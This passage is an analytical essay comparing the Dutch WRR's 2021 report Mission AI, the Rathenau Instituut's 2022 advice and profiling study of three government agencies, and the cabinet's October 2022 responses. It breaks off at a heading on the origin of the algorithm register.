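# The Rathenau Instituut and the WRR's 2021 report Mission AI

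## The two advisory bodies and the argument of Mission AI

The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR, after its Dutch name) and the Rathenau Instituut are Dutch public bodies that give politicians research-based advice. The WRR covers all government policy. The Rathenau Instituut specialises in technology assessment, research into the social effects of a technology to inform public debate and political decisions.

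In November 2021 the WRR gave the Dutch cabinet *Opgave ai* (2021), a report of some 500 pages on artificial intelligence by Prins, Sheikh and colleagues. An English version, *Mission AI* (2023), by Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers, followed. The WRR's main claim is that AI belongs in the same class as the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. It calls these "system technologies", meaning technologies that spread through the whole of society, keep improving and prompt further innovation. The council used the history of the earlier technologies to derive five tasks for government and eleven recommendations. The Rathenau Instituut, which later advised parliament on the report, had already been publishing on digital technology for years.

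### Who the two bodies are

The WRR began work provisionally in 1972, and an act of 30 June 1976 made it permanent. It informs and advises both government and parliament on questions that cut across policy fields and require a long-term view. The King appoints its members, who hold university chairs. The council sets its own work programme, but the cabinet can also ask it for advice, as it did on AI. The AI report is formally advice to the government, and the act gives the council grounds to expect a response. Corien Prins, the council's chair, and Frans Brom, its secretary, cited the act in their covering letter to Prime Minister Mark Rutte when they asked for the ministers' findings.

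The Rathenau Instituut's founding decree gives it the task of putting the social side of science, technology and innovation on the agenda, stimulating debate about it and supporting political decision-making, according to the institute's self-evaluation of its work from 2017 to 2022. The institute is part of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, and a governance document sets out its independence. Its primary audience is members of parliament, policymakers, administrators and journalists, followed by scientists, professionals, entrepreneurs and the general public.

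Both bodies are publicly funded. The WRR receives its money through the budget of the Ministry of General Affairs, which is the prime minister's department. The Rathenau Instituut is funded mainly by the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science. The education minister also appoints the chair of the institute's board, and the ministry draws up the terms for an evaluation every five years.

Roughly speaking, the WRR serves the cabinet and the Rathenau Instituut serves parliament. Between 2017 and 2022, however, the Rathenau Instituut studied not only petitions and citizens' initiatives for the House of Representatives, but also digital participation for the interior ministry, decision-making on radioactive waste for a state secretary and deepfakes for the European Parliament. The two bodies differ more clearly in their output. Mission AI is number 105 in the series of reports to the government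 that the WRR has published over nearly fifty years. The Rathenau Instituut published more than a hundred reports in those six years alone, and also ran workshops and public dialogues.

### From the cabinet's request to the English book

According to Blok (2021), in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, the state secretary for economic affairs requested the advice on the cabinet's behalf on 11 June 2018. The theme was "AI and public values". Public values are the goods that people expect government to protect, such as privacy, equal treatment, autonomy and safety. The cabinet also asked whether its existing policy instruments for AI were adequate.

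The WRR took almost three and a half years to answer. In that time the government's own use of algorithms became a national scandal. A court prohibited SyRI, a system for tracing fraud. The tax administration, partly using algorithms, falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, which led to the fall of the cabinet. Meanwhile, the WRR's project group spoke to more than 170 outside experts, visited NATO and the French government, and commissioned or wrote five working papers. One of these, by Sjoerd Bakker and Pim Korsten of the think tank Freedomlab, placed AI in the history of earlier technologies and provided much of the material for the report's analogy.

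Prins and Brom signed their letter on 5 November 2021. On 8 December the economic affairs minister, Stef Blok, sent the report to the House of Representatives without a substantive reply. He cited the report's length, the complexity of the tasks and the number of recommendations, and left the reply to the next cabinet, which gave it in October 2022.

The English book came out in early 2023, about two months after the launch of ChatGPT. In the preface, Sheikh and colleagues explain that they adapted the text for foreign readers but did not update it. The text does, however, mention the state secretary for digitalisation who took office in 2022. The most recent language model in their opening chronicle of AI news is GPT-3, from 2020, so the argument is about AI before the public had chatbots.

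The Rathenau Instituut's visible contribution to Mission AI is small. The WRR consulted Rinie van Est and Linda Kool, both of the institute, but the list of people consulted gives only names and employers, so their influence on the text is unknown. The chapters on international positioning and on policy both cite two Rathenau works from 2021, a study of public values in the use of human DNA data and a factsheet on the international mobility of AI scientists. In the policy chapter, one footnote cites both works for the statement that tracking people, including their behaviour, emotions or DNA characteristics, has become part of many companies' business model. The DNA study is clearly relevant to that statement, but the factsheet is a rather odd source for it. Sheikh and colleagues credit none of their recommendations to the institute.

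### What makes AI a system technology

Sheikh and colleagues begin by defining AI, in the wording of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, as systems that behave intelligently by analysing their environment and that act, with some autonomy, to reach specific goals. They reject the broader definition of AI as any use of algorithms because it would include pocket calculators and cookbook recipes. They also reject the narrower definition of AI as the full imitation of human intelligence because no existing system would meet it.

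The WRR concedes that the phrase "some degree of autonomy" in its definition of AI is vague, and notes that a similar definition by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson would also cover a thermostat. It accepts the vagueness because a stricter definition would have excluded most of the AI that governments used in 2021. Those systems did not involve deep learning, the technique behind the recent breakthroughs, but they raised many of the same problems.

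The next step comes from economics. In the 1990s Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general purpose technology" for technologies with three features:

- pervasiveness, meaning use in many sectors, products and production processes;
- continuing technical improvement, so that costs fall and efficiency rises;
- complementary innovations, meaning new inventions around the technology that raise productivity across the economy.

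Electricity passes this test, unlike a lawnmower. Sheikh and colleagues cite AI's spread across manufacturing, farming, finance, medicine and the public sector as evidence of the first feature, and growing computing power and better methods as evidence of the second. Their case for the third is weaker, for reasons discussed below.

Mission AI shows that AI fits the economists' term "general purpose technology", but calls it a "system technology" instead. The literature on general purpose technologies is mostly about growth figures, and scholars disagree about which technologies qualify and when each era began. The WRR wanted to study qualitative changes in work, power and daily life as such a technology becomes established. It chose the word "system" for two reasons. First, the technology is itself a system of parts, as electricity needs generators and cables and AI needs data and hardware.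 Second, it changes the systems of society through a long process of trial and negotiation that the WRR calls embedding.

### Why unpredictable effects call for permanent policy

The older cases offer four general lessons. First, embedding a system technology in society is slow, often taking decades, because people and organisations have to adapt too. Electricity took years to yield a net gain in productivity. Second, the effects are hard to foresee; Thomas Edison, for example, intended the gramophone as a dictation machine for offices. Third, nobody can therefore say in advance which public values a system technology will affect, because it may affect all of them. Fourth, regulation does not have to hinder success, because people more readily use what they trust.

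The argument of *Mission AI* depends mainly on the third of these lessons. By 2021 there were more than 300 sets of ethical codes and guidelines for AI, many organised around values such as transparency, privacy and non-discrimination. The Rathenau Instituut's 2017 report *Opwaarderen* had also named the values under pressure from digitalisation. Sheikh and colleagues consider such work important for the current debate, but they worry that policymakers will mistake a provisional list for a complete one and believe the matter settled once they have safeguarded everything on it.

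The WRR uses the Collingridge dilemma to answer the reasonable case for waiting until AI's effects are known. Early on, a technology is easy to steer, but nobody knows which rules it needs. Later the need is plain, but by then companies have built up power and earlier choices are hard to undo. Waiting therefore makes the right rules clearer but harder to impose. A single comprehensive law passed early would not solve the dilemma either, because lawmakers would have to guess at harms that do not exist yet. Government therefore has to keep learning, watch what happens, adjust the rules in small steps and keep enough control to intervene later. This is why Mission AI sets out five lasting tasks instead of a list of risks.

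### The car as the worked case

Sheikh and colleagues keep returning to the example of the car, and in their closing pages they ask the reader to imagine the year 1921. Henry Ford had recently shown that he could mass-produce cars. People called them horseless carriages and doubted their use, since horses still did many jobs better and there was no reliable road network.

Some early expectations of the car were wrong. Many people thought it would clean up the cities, where horse dung stank and spread disease, but exhaust fumes replaced the dung. The car also depended on steel, tyre dealers and above all roads, for which the United States passed federal road acts in 1916 and 1921. The WRR calls this adaptation of the surroundings to the machine "enveloping", a term it borrows from the philosopher Luciano Floridi.

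Market traders, riders and pedestrians protested as cars drove them off the street, and the car lobby did not persuade the public that roads were mainly for motor vehicles until the 1930s. Power in the industry was also concentrated. In the 1920s the United States and Canada made nearly 90 per cent of the world's cars, trucks and tractors, and three Detroit companies dominated the industry.

Regulation of cars came piece by piece. Nineteenth-century British laws had required someone to walk ahead of every mechanical vehicle with a red flag, which removed most of the advantage of having one. The Netherlands imposed its first urban speed limit in 1957, followed by motorway limits in 1974, compulsory front seat belts in 1975, regular roadworthiness tests in 1982 and seat belts for other passengers in 1992. These rules took 35 years to introduce, and no legislator could have drafted them in 1921.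 New public bodies grew up alongside them, including ones for vehicle registration and driving tests.

The case convincingly supports patient, cumulative policy but is less helpful on timing. The WRR wants government to take up its larger role sooner with AI than it did with earlier technologies. The useful rules in this case came late, which is a reason to avoid delay, but the only early intervention, the red flag, failed.

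### How well the analogy holds

Sheikh and colleagues raise the most serious objection themselves. Complementary innovation is one of the three defining features, but they admit that AI was too young in 2021 for anyone to demonstrate it conclusively. Instead of evidence, they cite consultancies such as McKinsey, PwC and Deloitte, which forecast large productivity gains. A few pages later, in the chapter's summary, they say AI has all three features, and in the policy chapter they drop the reservation entirely.

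Economists also have no agreed definition of a general purpose technology. By one count the literature contains 28 of them, while other authors recognise only a few. The WRR replies that it is looking for general patterns and doesn't need a strict classification or exact dates. This answers the dispute over numbers but not the problem of missing evidence, and it leaves the WRR free to choose its parallels, which it says it does "pragmatically". Its main cases all became indispensable, so the pattern is barely tested against technologies that looked equally promising and then stalled.

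AI also differs from the older cases because it can operate another technology with no person in between, a difference the book describes but does not pursue very far. In a self-driving car, the control system decides when to brake instead of a driver. Electricity and engines don't make decisions, so we can learn little from their history about responsibility for a machine's decisions.

None of this invalidates the policy advice, much of which would make sense for any technology that spreads quickly and is hard to predict. The analogy matters most for the claim that government's role is bound to grow, and the precedents of railways, power grids and roads strongly support that claim.

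### The five tasks and eleven recommendations

Each task answers a question and has two recommendations. The last recommendation stands apart and concerns the organisation of government itself.

Demystification (what is AI?)

1. Make learning about AI and its uses an explicit aim of government's own work.
2. Build "AI literacy" among the public, starting with algorithm registers.

Contextualisation (how will it work?)

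3. Choose a Dutch "AI identity", a set of priority fields, and adapt the technical surroundings there.
4. Train and certify the people who work with AI systems.

Engagement (who should take part?)

5. Help civil society organisations to extend their work to digital matters, and to AI above all.
6. Make sure that developers hear back from users and from the people whom AI affects.

Regulation (what rules are necessary?)

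7. Connect AI rules to a debate about the digital living environment, and set a broad legislative agenda.
8. Use legislation to steer surveillance, the imbalance between public and private interests, and concentrated power.

Positioning (how does the country relate to others?)

9. Strengthen Dutch competitiveness through "AI diplomacy", chiefly within the EU.
10. Prepare the country's defences against information warfare and the export of digital dictatorship.

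Closing recommendation

11. Build a policy infrastructure for AI, beginning with an AI coordination centre under a ministerial subcommittee.

Some of this was already under way. An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms that government bodies use, with their purpose and expected effects. Amsterdam already had one, and in January 2021, ten months before the report, the House of Representatives adopted a motion for a national one after its inquiry into the childcare benefits scandal. The WRR added the conditions that a register should lead to a conversation with the people affected and that government should review it periodically. The legislative agenda had an older model in a 1998 Dutch policy paper on law for the "information superhighway", which combined principles with a list of statutes to amend and a plan for amending them.

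The AI coordination centre was the most concrete institutional proposal. It would bring together policy departments, regulators and implementing agencies (the public bodies that carry out laws, for instance by paying benefits), track AI projects inside and outside government, and help prepare the legislative agenda. Because it would have no policymaking powers, at least at first, Prins and colleagues thought the committee of ministers above it essential for turning its findings into decisions quickly. They considered a separate ministry or a single AI regulator premature. The English edition explains that an "algorithm authority" with the power to decide what is permissible would need a thorough knowledge of the rules and practices in fields as far apart as healthcare, transport and defence.

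## How the Rathenau Instituut's advice on AI compares with the WRR's

The Digital Affairs committee of the House of Representatives asked the Rathenau Instituut which three points the committee should prioritize in light of the WRR's recommendations in Mission AI, and where the law on AI had gaps or unwanted overlaps. The Rathenau Instituut answered on 12 May 2022 in a two-page paper, *Versterking kennispositie AI commissie Digitale Zaken*.

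That month the institute also published a much longer study of how three implementing agencies protect human rights when they profile people. The study is not a reply to the WRR. Its interviews ended in September 2021, before Mission AI appeared, and it cites two older WRR reports but not that one. So where the study and Mission AI agree, that does not show that one drew on the other, although the WRR had consulted Linda Kool, who co-wrote the study.

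### What the institute told parliament

The committee had asked for a top three, but the institute named only two of the WRR's five tasks, contextualisation and regulation, as the core of the committee's work. It gave no reason for leaving out the other three, though the choice suits a committee that scrutinises laws and their application. The institute also saw a role for the committee in putting new developments such as 6G and satellite communication on the agenda in time, and in coordinating with other committees on matters that cross sectors, such as data sharing and security.

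The Rathenau Instituut noted that it and the WRR both take a broad view of what AI means. Many digital systems collect data, analyse them and act on the result. A smart thermostat, for example, records the residents' habits, works out when the house most needs heating and heats it accordingly. Since AI is only one part of such a device, the institute concluded that parliament cannot consider AI apart from sensors, platforms, the internet or virtual reality.

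Prins and colleagues agree with the institute that AI is closely interwoven with other digital technology, but they argue that it deserves separate attention because it has its own science and history and became a social phenomenon much later than the computer or the internet. This difference affects who should deal with AI. The institute was advising a committee whose field is a broad cluster of digital technologies, whereas the WRR wanted a coordination centre specifically for AI. The difference is smaller at ministerial level, because the ministerial subcommittee that the WRR proposed would discuss important questions about digitalisation in general.

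The institute also argued that the political choices become visible only in a concrete application, when it becomes clear which interests are at stake, which groups the technology affects and who may win or lose. It made the same point about the law, with two examples. Political micro-targeting, in which a campaign uses personal data to send different messages to small groups of voters, touches on privacy law, electoral law, media law, consumer law and competition law. In the electricity market, the use of data and algorithms concerns three supervisors: the consumer and markets authority, the data protection authority and the telecoms agency. The European Data Governance Act applies as well, and the AI Act was due to follow. Both examples show that the legal picture is complicated, but the institute did not point to an actual gap in the law in either case.

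Its last point was that laws, old or new, work only with effective supervision. The European Union was preparing several digital laws at once, each with new supervisory tasks, and the new Dutch coalition had announced an algorithm supervisor. Nobody yet knew how these tasks would fit together. The institute therefore advised the committee to keep checking how the Netherlands organised supervision, even after parliament had passed the laws.

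### How the study of profiling worked

Hamer, Lemmens and Kool (2022) carried out the study *Algoritmes afwegen* ("Weighing algorithms") for the Interior Ministry between July 2021 and March 2022. The ministry had already sponsored several guidelines on algorithms and human rights, but little was known about what agencies did with them. The researchers defined profiling systems as learning algorithms that predict how individuals will behave, so that an official, rather than the system, can decide whom to select for help or investigation.

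The researchers first used the literature to identify four groups of rights at risk: privacy, equality, freedom (chiefly the right to information) and procedural rights such as the right to object. They then interviewed thirteen employees of three national agencies and discussed the provisional findings with outside experts in two meetings in November 2021.

The design limits what the study can prove. The agencies had to be willing to take part and say that they were already working to reduce the risks, so they are probably better than average at doing so. The board of one agency and the data protection officer of another declined to be interviewed. The researchers relied on the agencies' accounts of the pilots and did not examine the systems.

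### The three pilots

- **CJIB**, the agency that collects fines, was developing a system to decide whom to telephone about an unpaid traffic fine. It concerns people who have ignored a second reminder. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of branching questions, predicts who is likely to pay without a bailiff. The CJIB reported 30 per cent more effectiveness than without the instrument.
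- **SVB**, which pays state pensions and child benefit, was developing SWAN, a system to find pensioners who receive a single person's pension while living with someone.
- **UWV**, which runs employee insurance such as unemployment benefit, was developing three "risk scans". Two look for people who are unemployed through their own fault or who are staying abroad unlawfully, and one looks for people who need extra help with job applications. The UWV reported that its scans were 2.5 to 8 times as effective as a random sample.

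All three agencies expected to bring their systems into regular use around 2022, after two to three years of development.

### What the researchers found

Profiling was still a small part of the agencies' work. Most of their algorithms were rule-based, with every step written out by people as an if-then instruction, for example to calculate a benefit. Most of the new pilots were for enforcement. The agencies wanted to use profiling more often to help people, but found this harder to finance. The agency that offers the help takes on costs that other organisations used to bear, even if the government as a whole saves money.

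Privacy protection was more mature than the protection of other rights. Data protection officers, whom European law requires these agencies to have, had several times rejected plans for profiling systems. For the other rights, the agencies were still looking for clear guidance. They had so many guidelines that some employees could no longer make sense of them, and one SVB employee wanted the ministry to say which were the right ones. Each agency also had its own method for detecting bias and its own contacts with scientists, and none published its test reports.

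Human investigators at the UWV do not know whether a case came from a risk scan, a tip or a random sample. This guards against prejudice, since an investigator who knows that a computer suspects fraud may judge a small mistake more harshly. The UWV also saw this as a way to make its decisions explainable. But as Hamer and colleagues observe, the investigator can then explain only why there was fraud, not why the algorithm picked out this person.

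All three agencies considered their profiling proportionate, meaning that the benefits justified the risks, but the evidence for this was thin. The researchers could not compare the agencies' figures on effectiveness, and the agencies did not always count the cost of safeguards such as ethics advisers and bias tests. The interviews also did not show that the agencies had always weighed profiling against an alternative with little or no risk to human rights.

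### The seven recommendations

Hamer and colleagues addressed their advice to every implementing agency that uses profiling, and in places to ministries and the legislature.

1. Make legal requirements and ethical principles easier to apply. Each agency should draw up a framework that states who is responsible for which right, check periodically that it is complete and compare it with those of other agencies.
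2. Encourage ethical expertise throughout the organisation, through training, an ethics adviser, a citizens' panel and shared lessons about ethics committees.
3. Keep investing in privacy checks, and give the data protection officer a position from which to intervene.
4. Strengthen bias testing. Agencies should be more open about their methods, and a national platform should develop and share expertise.
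5. Inform people actively. This means a faster introduction of the algorithm register, information that citizens' panels have helped to develop, and clear, consistent language.
6. Strengthen procedural rights. Agencies should review their complaints procedure for each new profiling system. The legislature should clarify how explainable learning algorithms must be and consider further rules, particularly for unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns without labelled examples.
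7. Avoid tunnel vision. Agencies should keep the "zero option" of not profiling on the table, measure effectiveness in comparable ways and explore profiling that supports people.

The agencies had chosen not to use unsupervised learning, because they could not explain its results, but their developers were experimenting with it. The researchers therefore wanted the legislature to look at it instead of relying on the agencies' restraint. They also warned against focusing on learning systems and neglecting the older rule-based ones, which often carry out decisions automatically and can be hard to correct.

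### The two sets of advice side by side

Most of the differences in the advice arise because Mission AI covers the whole of society, while the institute's two publications of May 2022 cover one committee's work and one practice at government agencies.

| Subject | WRR | Rathenau Instituut, May 2022 | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers and information | Set up registers, use them to start a conversation and review them periodically | Speed up the register and develop the information with citizens' panels | Agreement |
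| Staff skills | Train and certify those who operate AI or are responsible for its use | Train all staff, especially in law and ethics, and appoint an ethics adviser | Different emphasis |
| Feedback from affected people | A compulsory standard for feedback to developers in the public sector | Citizens' panels and a review of complaints procedures | Complementary |
| Legislation | A broad legislative agenda | An analysis of gaps by the cabinet and clearer rules on explanation | Apparent conflict |
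| Supervision | Too early for a separate AI regulator | Check how old and new supervisors will work together | Different questions |
| Corporate power | Use legislation to counter concentrated power and public dependence on companies | Market dominance appears only as a subject of new EU laws | No recommendation from the institute |
| Central coordination | An AI coordination centre under a ministerial subcommittee | Overview by the parliamentary committee, a coordinating ministry and a platform for bias testing | Different levels, some overlap |
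| International policy | AI diplomacy and defence against information warfare | EU legislation and cooperation between supervisors | Narrower scope |

The institute says almost nothing about corporate power and geopolitics in these two publications, but this does not describe its work as a whole. Neither the ministry nor the committee had asked about information warfare, and the institute had studied related subjects, such as deepfakes, elsewhere.

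The two bodies differ less on supervision than they seem to. The WRR had called a separate AI regulator premature. Six months later, the Rathenau Instituut took the coalition's plan for an algorithm supervisor as given and asked how it would work alongside the existing authorities. It did not argue for or against the plan.

The study unintentionally supports the WRR on coordination. Hamer and colleagues found agencies solving the same problems separately and asking for central direction, the kind of gap the WRR's coordination centre was meant to fill. Their national platform for bias testing would do part of that work, but without the centre's link to ministers.

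The two bodies come closest to disagreeing about how cautious the government should be in using algorithms. The WRR worried that the government had become afraid of algorithms after SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal, and would miss chances to improve its work. It wanted agencies to have room to experiment and make mistakes, within the limits set by public values, without immediate political punishment. Hamer and colleagues worried more that agencies under pressure to be efficient would not seriously consider doing without profiling. But the WRR also criticised the government for embracing technology too hastily, as with the Dutch coronavirus app, which it announced before asking what an app could contribute and whether doctors and health services would have preferred something else. Asking those questions first amounts to considering the zero option, so the two bodies differ in emphasis.

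### Does a broad legislative agenda conflict with a case-by-case approach?

The WRR wanted the legislature to draw up a broad agenda for AI soon. The Rathenau Instituut told parliament that gaps in the law become apparent only in a concrete application. If so, it is hard to see what the agenda could contain.

The two bodies disagree less than they first appear to. The WRR bases its case on how unpredictable AI's effects are, and Prins and colleagues accept that not every new application needs a new law. The Rathenau Instituut, meanwhile, did not want parliament to wait for each problem to arise. It asked the cabinet to analyse where the gaps are, and the committee to keep an overview of how different laws work across sectors. Such an analysis would be a sensible first step towards a legislative agenda.

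The two bodies also looked for different kinds of problems. A check of one application can show that two statutes contradict each other or that no supervisor is responsible. The WRR's agenda was mainly about developments that build up across many applications, such as surveillance and concentrated power. The combined effect of these systems may be undesirable even if each one is lawful. Hamer and colleagues also recognised this and advised agencies to consider the combined effect of their profiling systems on people's rights.

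The remaining difference is about timing. Suppose a few companies are gaining control of the data and computing power that public services depend on, but no single application has yet revealed a legal gap. The WRR would have the legislature act at this stage, because the companies may be too powerful later. The institute's paper offers no solution for this case. It refers to European laws on market dominance, but its method starts from applications and so tends to find such problems late. The two approaches are compatible as long as case-by-case analysis is not the only kind used.

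### An illustration: the state pension pilot

The SVB's pilot illustrates what the two sets of recommendations would mean in practice. The recommendations are general, and this example applies them to one system as Hamer and colleagues described it before its planned launch in 2022.

Pensioners who live alone can receive a higher state pension than those who live with someone. If two of them move in together without reporting it, knowingly or not, both receive too much, and the SVB may later reclaim a large sum. SWAN calculates a risk score for such cases, focusing mainly on the moment when people start living together. It supplements an older rule-based system, and a staff member always determines whether there was misuse.

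During the pilot, SWAN selected mostly men. When colleagues discussed this, the enforcement staff trusted their own judgement and experience and did not always seem to allow for unconscious bias. The SVB has since held a first awareness session.

Selecting more men than women does not by itself prove discrimination, since more men might be breaking the rule. One test is to compare how often the system selects men and women who have done nothing wrong, known as false positives. In an invented example, 10,000 men and 10,000 women are correctly receiving a single person's pension, and SWAN selects 400 of the men and 100 of the women. An innocent man is then four times as likely to face an investigation as an innocent woman. To estimate such rates, the SVB also has to investigate people whom SWAN did not select. It planned to add random cases to the selection to keep testing the algorithm.

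Even a good result would not settle the matter, because scientists do not agree on a definition of bias. The Rathenau Instituut's *Non-discriminatie bij algoritmes*, a message to parliament from November 2022, says that politicians expect zero discrimination from implementing agencies, but the agencies cannot guarantee it.

Under the institute's recommendations, the SVB would explain publicly how it tests for bias and share its method with other agencies. The WRR's recommendations would require the people who work with the scores to have training and a certificate showing that they understand margins of error, know whether the system tends to produce false positives or false negatives, and do not simply follow its advice.

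Both bodies would want SWAN in the algorithm register. The WRR would add a conversation with pensioners and a periodic review of the register. The Rathenau Instituut would have a citizens' panel judge whether the entry is useful and understandable. That should be easy for the SVB, which already had panels of 200 to 250 people.

If SWAN selects a widower whose daughter has been staying with him, and the investigation clears him, the institute's advice mainly protects him as someone with a complaint. The SVB would have to review its complaints procedure before introducing SWAN, which its staff did not mention in the interviews, and the legislature would have to clarify whether he may know why the algorithm selected him. The WRR puts more emphasis on learning from his case. Under its compulsory feedback standard, the developers would hear about the error and could find out whether SWAN often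 mistakes visiting relatives for partners. The WRR would also strengthen organisations that represent people like him, so they could raise the problem for the whole group.

Before all of this, the institute's zero option would require the SVB to compare SWAN, including the cost of its data scientists, ethics sessions and bias tests, with a simpler measure, such as a yearly letter reminding pensioners to report a change in their household. If the letter prevented most overpayments, the case for scoring pensioners would be weak, even if the SVB had tested the algorithm carefully.

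## How the cabinet answered both bodies in October 2022

On 7 October 2022, eleven months after the WRR presented Mission AI, the House of Representatives received three letters about AI and algorithms. No. 943 is the cabinet response to Mission AI, and no. 922 is the response to *Algoritmes afwegen*, the Rathenau Instituut's study of profiling. No. 924, on public control of algorithms, mainly reports progress on motions from the House. In no. 943, the Dutch cabinet (Nederlands kabinet, 2022) wrote that the other two letters deal with the government's own use of algorithms and can be read alongside no. 943.

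The cabinet agreed with the WRR's diagnosis but followed only some of its recommendations. It promised action on all seven of the Rathenau Instituut's recommendations, although several promises were vaguer than the advice.

### How the ministries divided the work

Six members of the government signed no. 943: economic affairs minister Micky Adriaansens, state secretary for digitalisation Alexandra van Huffelen, and the ministers of justice, legal protection, foreign affairs and foreign trade. Adriaansens's ministry took the lead. A week earlier, its digital economy directorate had advised her on the response for the Council of Ministers and recorded that the other five had agreed (Ministerie van EZK, 2022).

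Van Huffelen, who worked at the Interior Ministry, was the only signatory of the other two letters, though she also signed no. 924 on behalf of the ministers of economic affairs and legal protection. So the economic affairs ministry led on AI in society as a whole, and the Interior Ministry led on algorithms inside government.

The ministries still had to agree on the text. Van Huffelen's officials listed the main points of discussion in a memo to her, *Verzending verzamelbrief publieke controle op algoritmen* (2022). The ministries had agreed to test whether agencies could carry out the new measures, to let each public body keep its own algorithm register, and to concentrate on high-risk algorithms. The first point also mattered to parliament, where the Digital Affairs committee (2022) had asked Adriaansens in April to consider in the response to the WRR whether laws would be workable in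 practice.

### The answers to the WRR

The cabinet endorsed Mission AI's central claim that AI is a system technology with a broad and fundamental effect on the economy and society. It also agreed that AI needs lasting attention and that no single ministry can provide it. But it stressed that AI can support public values as well as threaten them, with examples such as image recognition that helps doctors diagnose cancer.

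An annex, *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport 'Opgave AI'*, contains the cabinet's answers to the individual recommendations. The cabinet did not label its answers as acceptances or refusals, so the last column below is an interpretation. "Redirected" means that the cabinet broadly shared the aim but relied on an existing programme, EU law or another body.

| WRR recommendation | The cabinet's answer | Result |
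|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning within government | Agrees; cites training, small projects and a 2021 strategy | Accepted |
| 2. AI literacy and registers | Will set up a register and later make it compulsory; €2 million a year for digital skills | Accepted |
| 3. Dutch AI identity | Prefers themes that cut across sectors | Declined |
| 4. Training and certification | Looks to the AI Act and technical standards | Redirected |
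| 5. Stronger civil society | Lists existing partnerships and courses | Redirected |
| 6. Feedback to developers | Agrees; relies on the draft AI Act and a government guideline | Redirected |
| 7. Broad legislative agenda | Sees no use in broad choices in advance | Declined |
| 8. Laws on surveillance and concentrated power | Agrees; considers the EU the most effective level | Redirected |
| 9. AI diplomacy | Agrees; lists partnerships and trade missions | Accepted |
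| 10. Defence against information warfare and digital dictatorship | Lists export controls, investment screening and threat assessments | Redirected |
| 11. AI coordination centre | Chooses a committee of officials and regular talks between ministries | Redirected |

Even when the cabinet accepted a recommendation, it often pointed to work already under way. It mainly cited a strategy from September 2021, two months before Mission AI, as evidence of learning within government. The €2 million a year for digital skills from 2022 to 2026 came from the coalition agreement's budget and was meant to help people take part in digital society generally, as well as think critically about AI.

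The cabinet refused to choose priority fields because AI has such a broad effect. It preferred to invest in knowledge that many sectors can use, under themes such as data sharing and human-centred AI. It also called human-centred AI a core value of the Dutch AI identity, which kept the WRR's phrase "AI identity" but replaced a choice of fields with a general principle. The reasoning is consistent with the idea of AI as a system technology, but it leaves open where the country should adapt the technical surroundings first.

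On the legislative agenda, the cabinet agreed that government should steer how AI is embedded in society and set rules where necessary. But it argued that the right instrument depends on the context and may be a law, a guideline, a financial incentive or a form of self-regulation, so it saw no point in making broad choices in advance about how to regulate. It also relied on its November 2020 conclusion that the general legal framework was largely fit for the future with regard to algorithms. That conclusion was a year older than Mission AI, so it is a weak answer to the WRR's new argument about AI's wider effects, for example on jobs and energy use.

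The cabinet's position is closer to the Rathenau Instituut's case-by-case approach. But the institute had also advised the cabinet to analyse gaps in the law, and the annex contains no general analysis of them. It does mention a study of what counts as personal data and an expected European proposal on liability.

The cabinet responded on staff training and certification by pointing to the draft AI Act, which would require organisations using high-risk AI to assign human oversight to someone with suitable competence, training and authority. The cabinet expected technical standards to clarify what "suitable" means. Until then it would follow the work on standards and support research and voluntary courses, but it did not promise a Dutch certificate.

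According to the annex, the draft AI Act would require feedback between developers, users and the citizens affected by a high-risk system. But its two examples involve only developers, who must explain how a system works, and users, who must report risks. In the letter on public control of algorithms (Ministerie van BZK, 2022), Van Huffelen wrote on the same day that the Netherlands was still pressing for systems to be transparent to the people subject to them. The cabinet also cited a 2021 guideline under which public bodies should evaluate their algorithms regularly, which is less than the compulsory standard the WRR wanted.

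**Corporate power.** The cabinet fully agreed that limiting surveillance by companies requires changing the digital market itself, as well as regulating particular kinds of data collection. It left this change to European laws such as the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without the user's consent.

In the summer of 2022 the cabinet had set up the Ambtelijke Commissie Digitalisering, a committee of directors-general from almost all ministries. To support it, the ministries would hold regular talks about AI, collect information from implementing agencies and regulators, and keep track of relevant research and policy. The WRR had wanted its coordination centre to do much the same. But the committee deals with digitalisation in general, and it advises the existing ministerial subcommittees, whereas the WRR wanted a new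 subcommittee. The cabinet had also just declined to draw up a legislative agenda, and it gave nobody the task of preparing one.

The cabinet went further on supervision than the WRR, which considered a separate AI regulator premature. It planned to set up an algorithm supervisor during 2023, with a budget of €1 million that year, rising to €3.6 million in 2026. The supervisor would start with tasks that did not require new legal powers. The coalition agreement already included the supervisor, and the cabinet did not discuss the WRR's objection.

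In the annex, the cabinet mentions the Rathenau Instituut only as a source of statistics. In a footnote on AI diplomacy, it refers readers to the institute's website for a comparison of Dutch investment in AI with that of other countries.

### The promise to act on all seven Rathenau recommendations

No. 922 has quite a different tone. Van Huffelen, whose ministry had commissioned *Algoritmes afwegen*, agreed with the recommendations and promised at the end of the letter to act on all of them. She also shared the study's concern that government used algorithms mainly to catch abuse and too little to help people, and its view that government should use them only when really necessary (Ministerie van BZK, 2022).

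Her main measure was an "implementation framework", a single guide to the many existing instruments that would tell public bodies which one to use and when. She planned to develop it over the following year. It was her answer to the agencies' complaint that they had too many guidelines, and it would also cover bias tests, human control and the right to object. She also planned to:

- ask about 20 public bodies to carry out an IAMA, an assessment of an algorithm's effects on human rights;
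- hold expert meetings from that autumn at which public bodies could share knowledge, including about bias tests;
- increase the budget of the data protection authority by €4 million in 2023, €6 million in 2024 and €8 million a year from 2025;
- invest in a digital assistant that alerts people to benefits they may be entitled to.

The series of meetings falls short of the national platform for bias testing that the Rathenau Instituut had asked for. Van Huffelen also did not take up its request for clearer legislation. She referred to explainability as a subject for the framework, but she considered the existing legal safeguards sufficient and did not mention unsupervised learning.

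The three letters also differ on how binding the framework would be. In no. 922 Van Huffelen wrote of using it to make requirements compulsory. In no. 924 she wrote that it would advise public bodies to observe the necessary safeguards. In no. 943 the cabinet described safeguards that public bodies must observe.

The government strategy of September 2021 already included the plan for the framework. Van Huffelen noted that the Rathenau Instituut had also argued for bringing the instruments together. The study probably strengthened the case for it.

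A plausible reason for the institute's warmer reception is that its advice concerned the daily work of public bodies, and one state secretary could adopt much of it without changing how the cabinet was organised. The WRR had asked the government as a whole to agree on national priorities, a programme of laws and a new centre.

### Where the algorithm register came from

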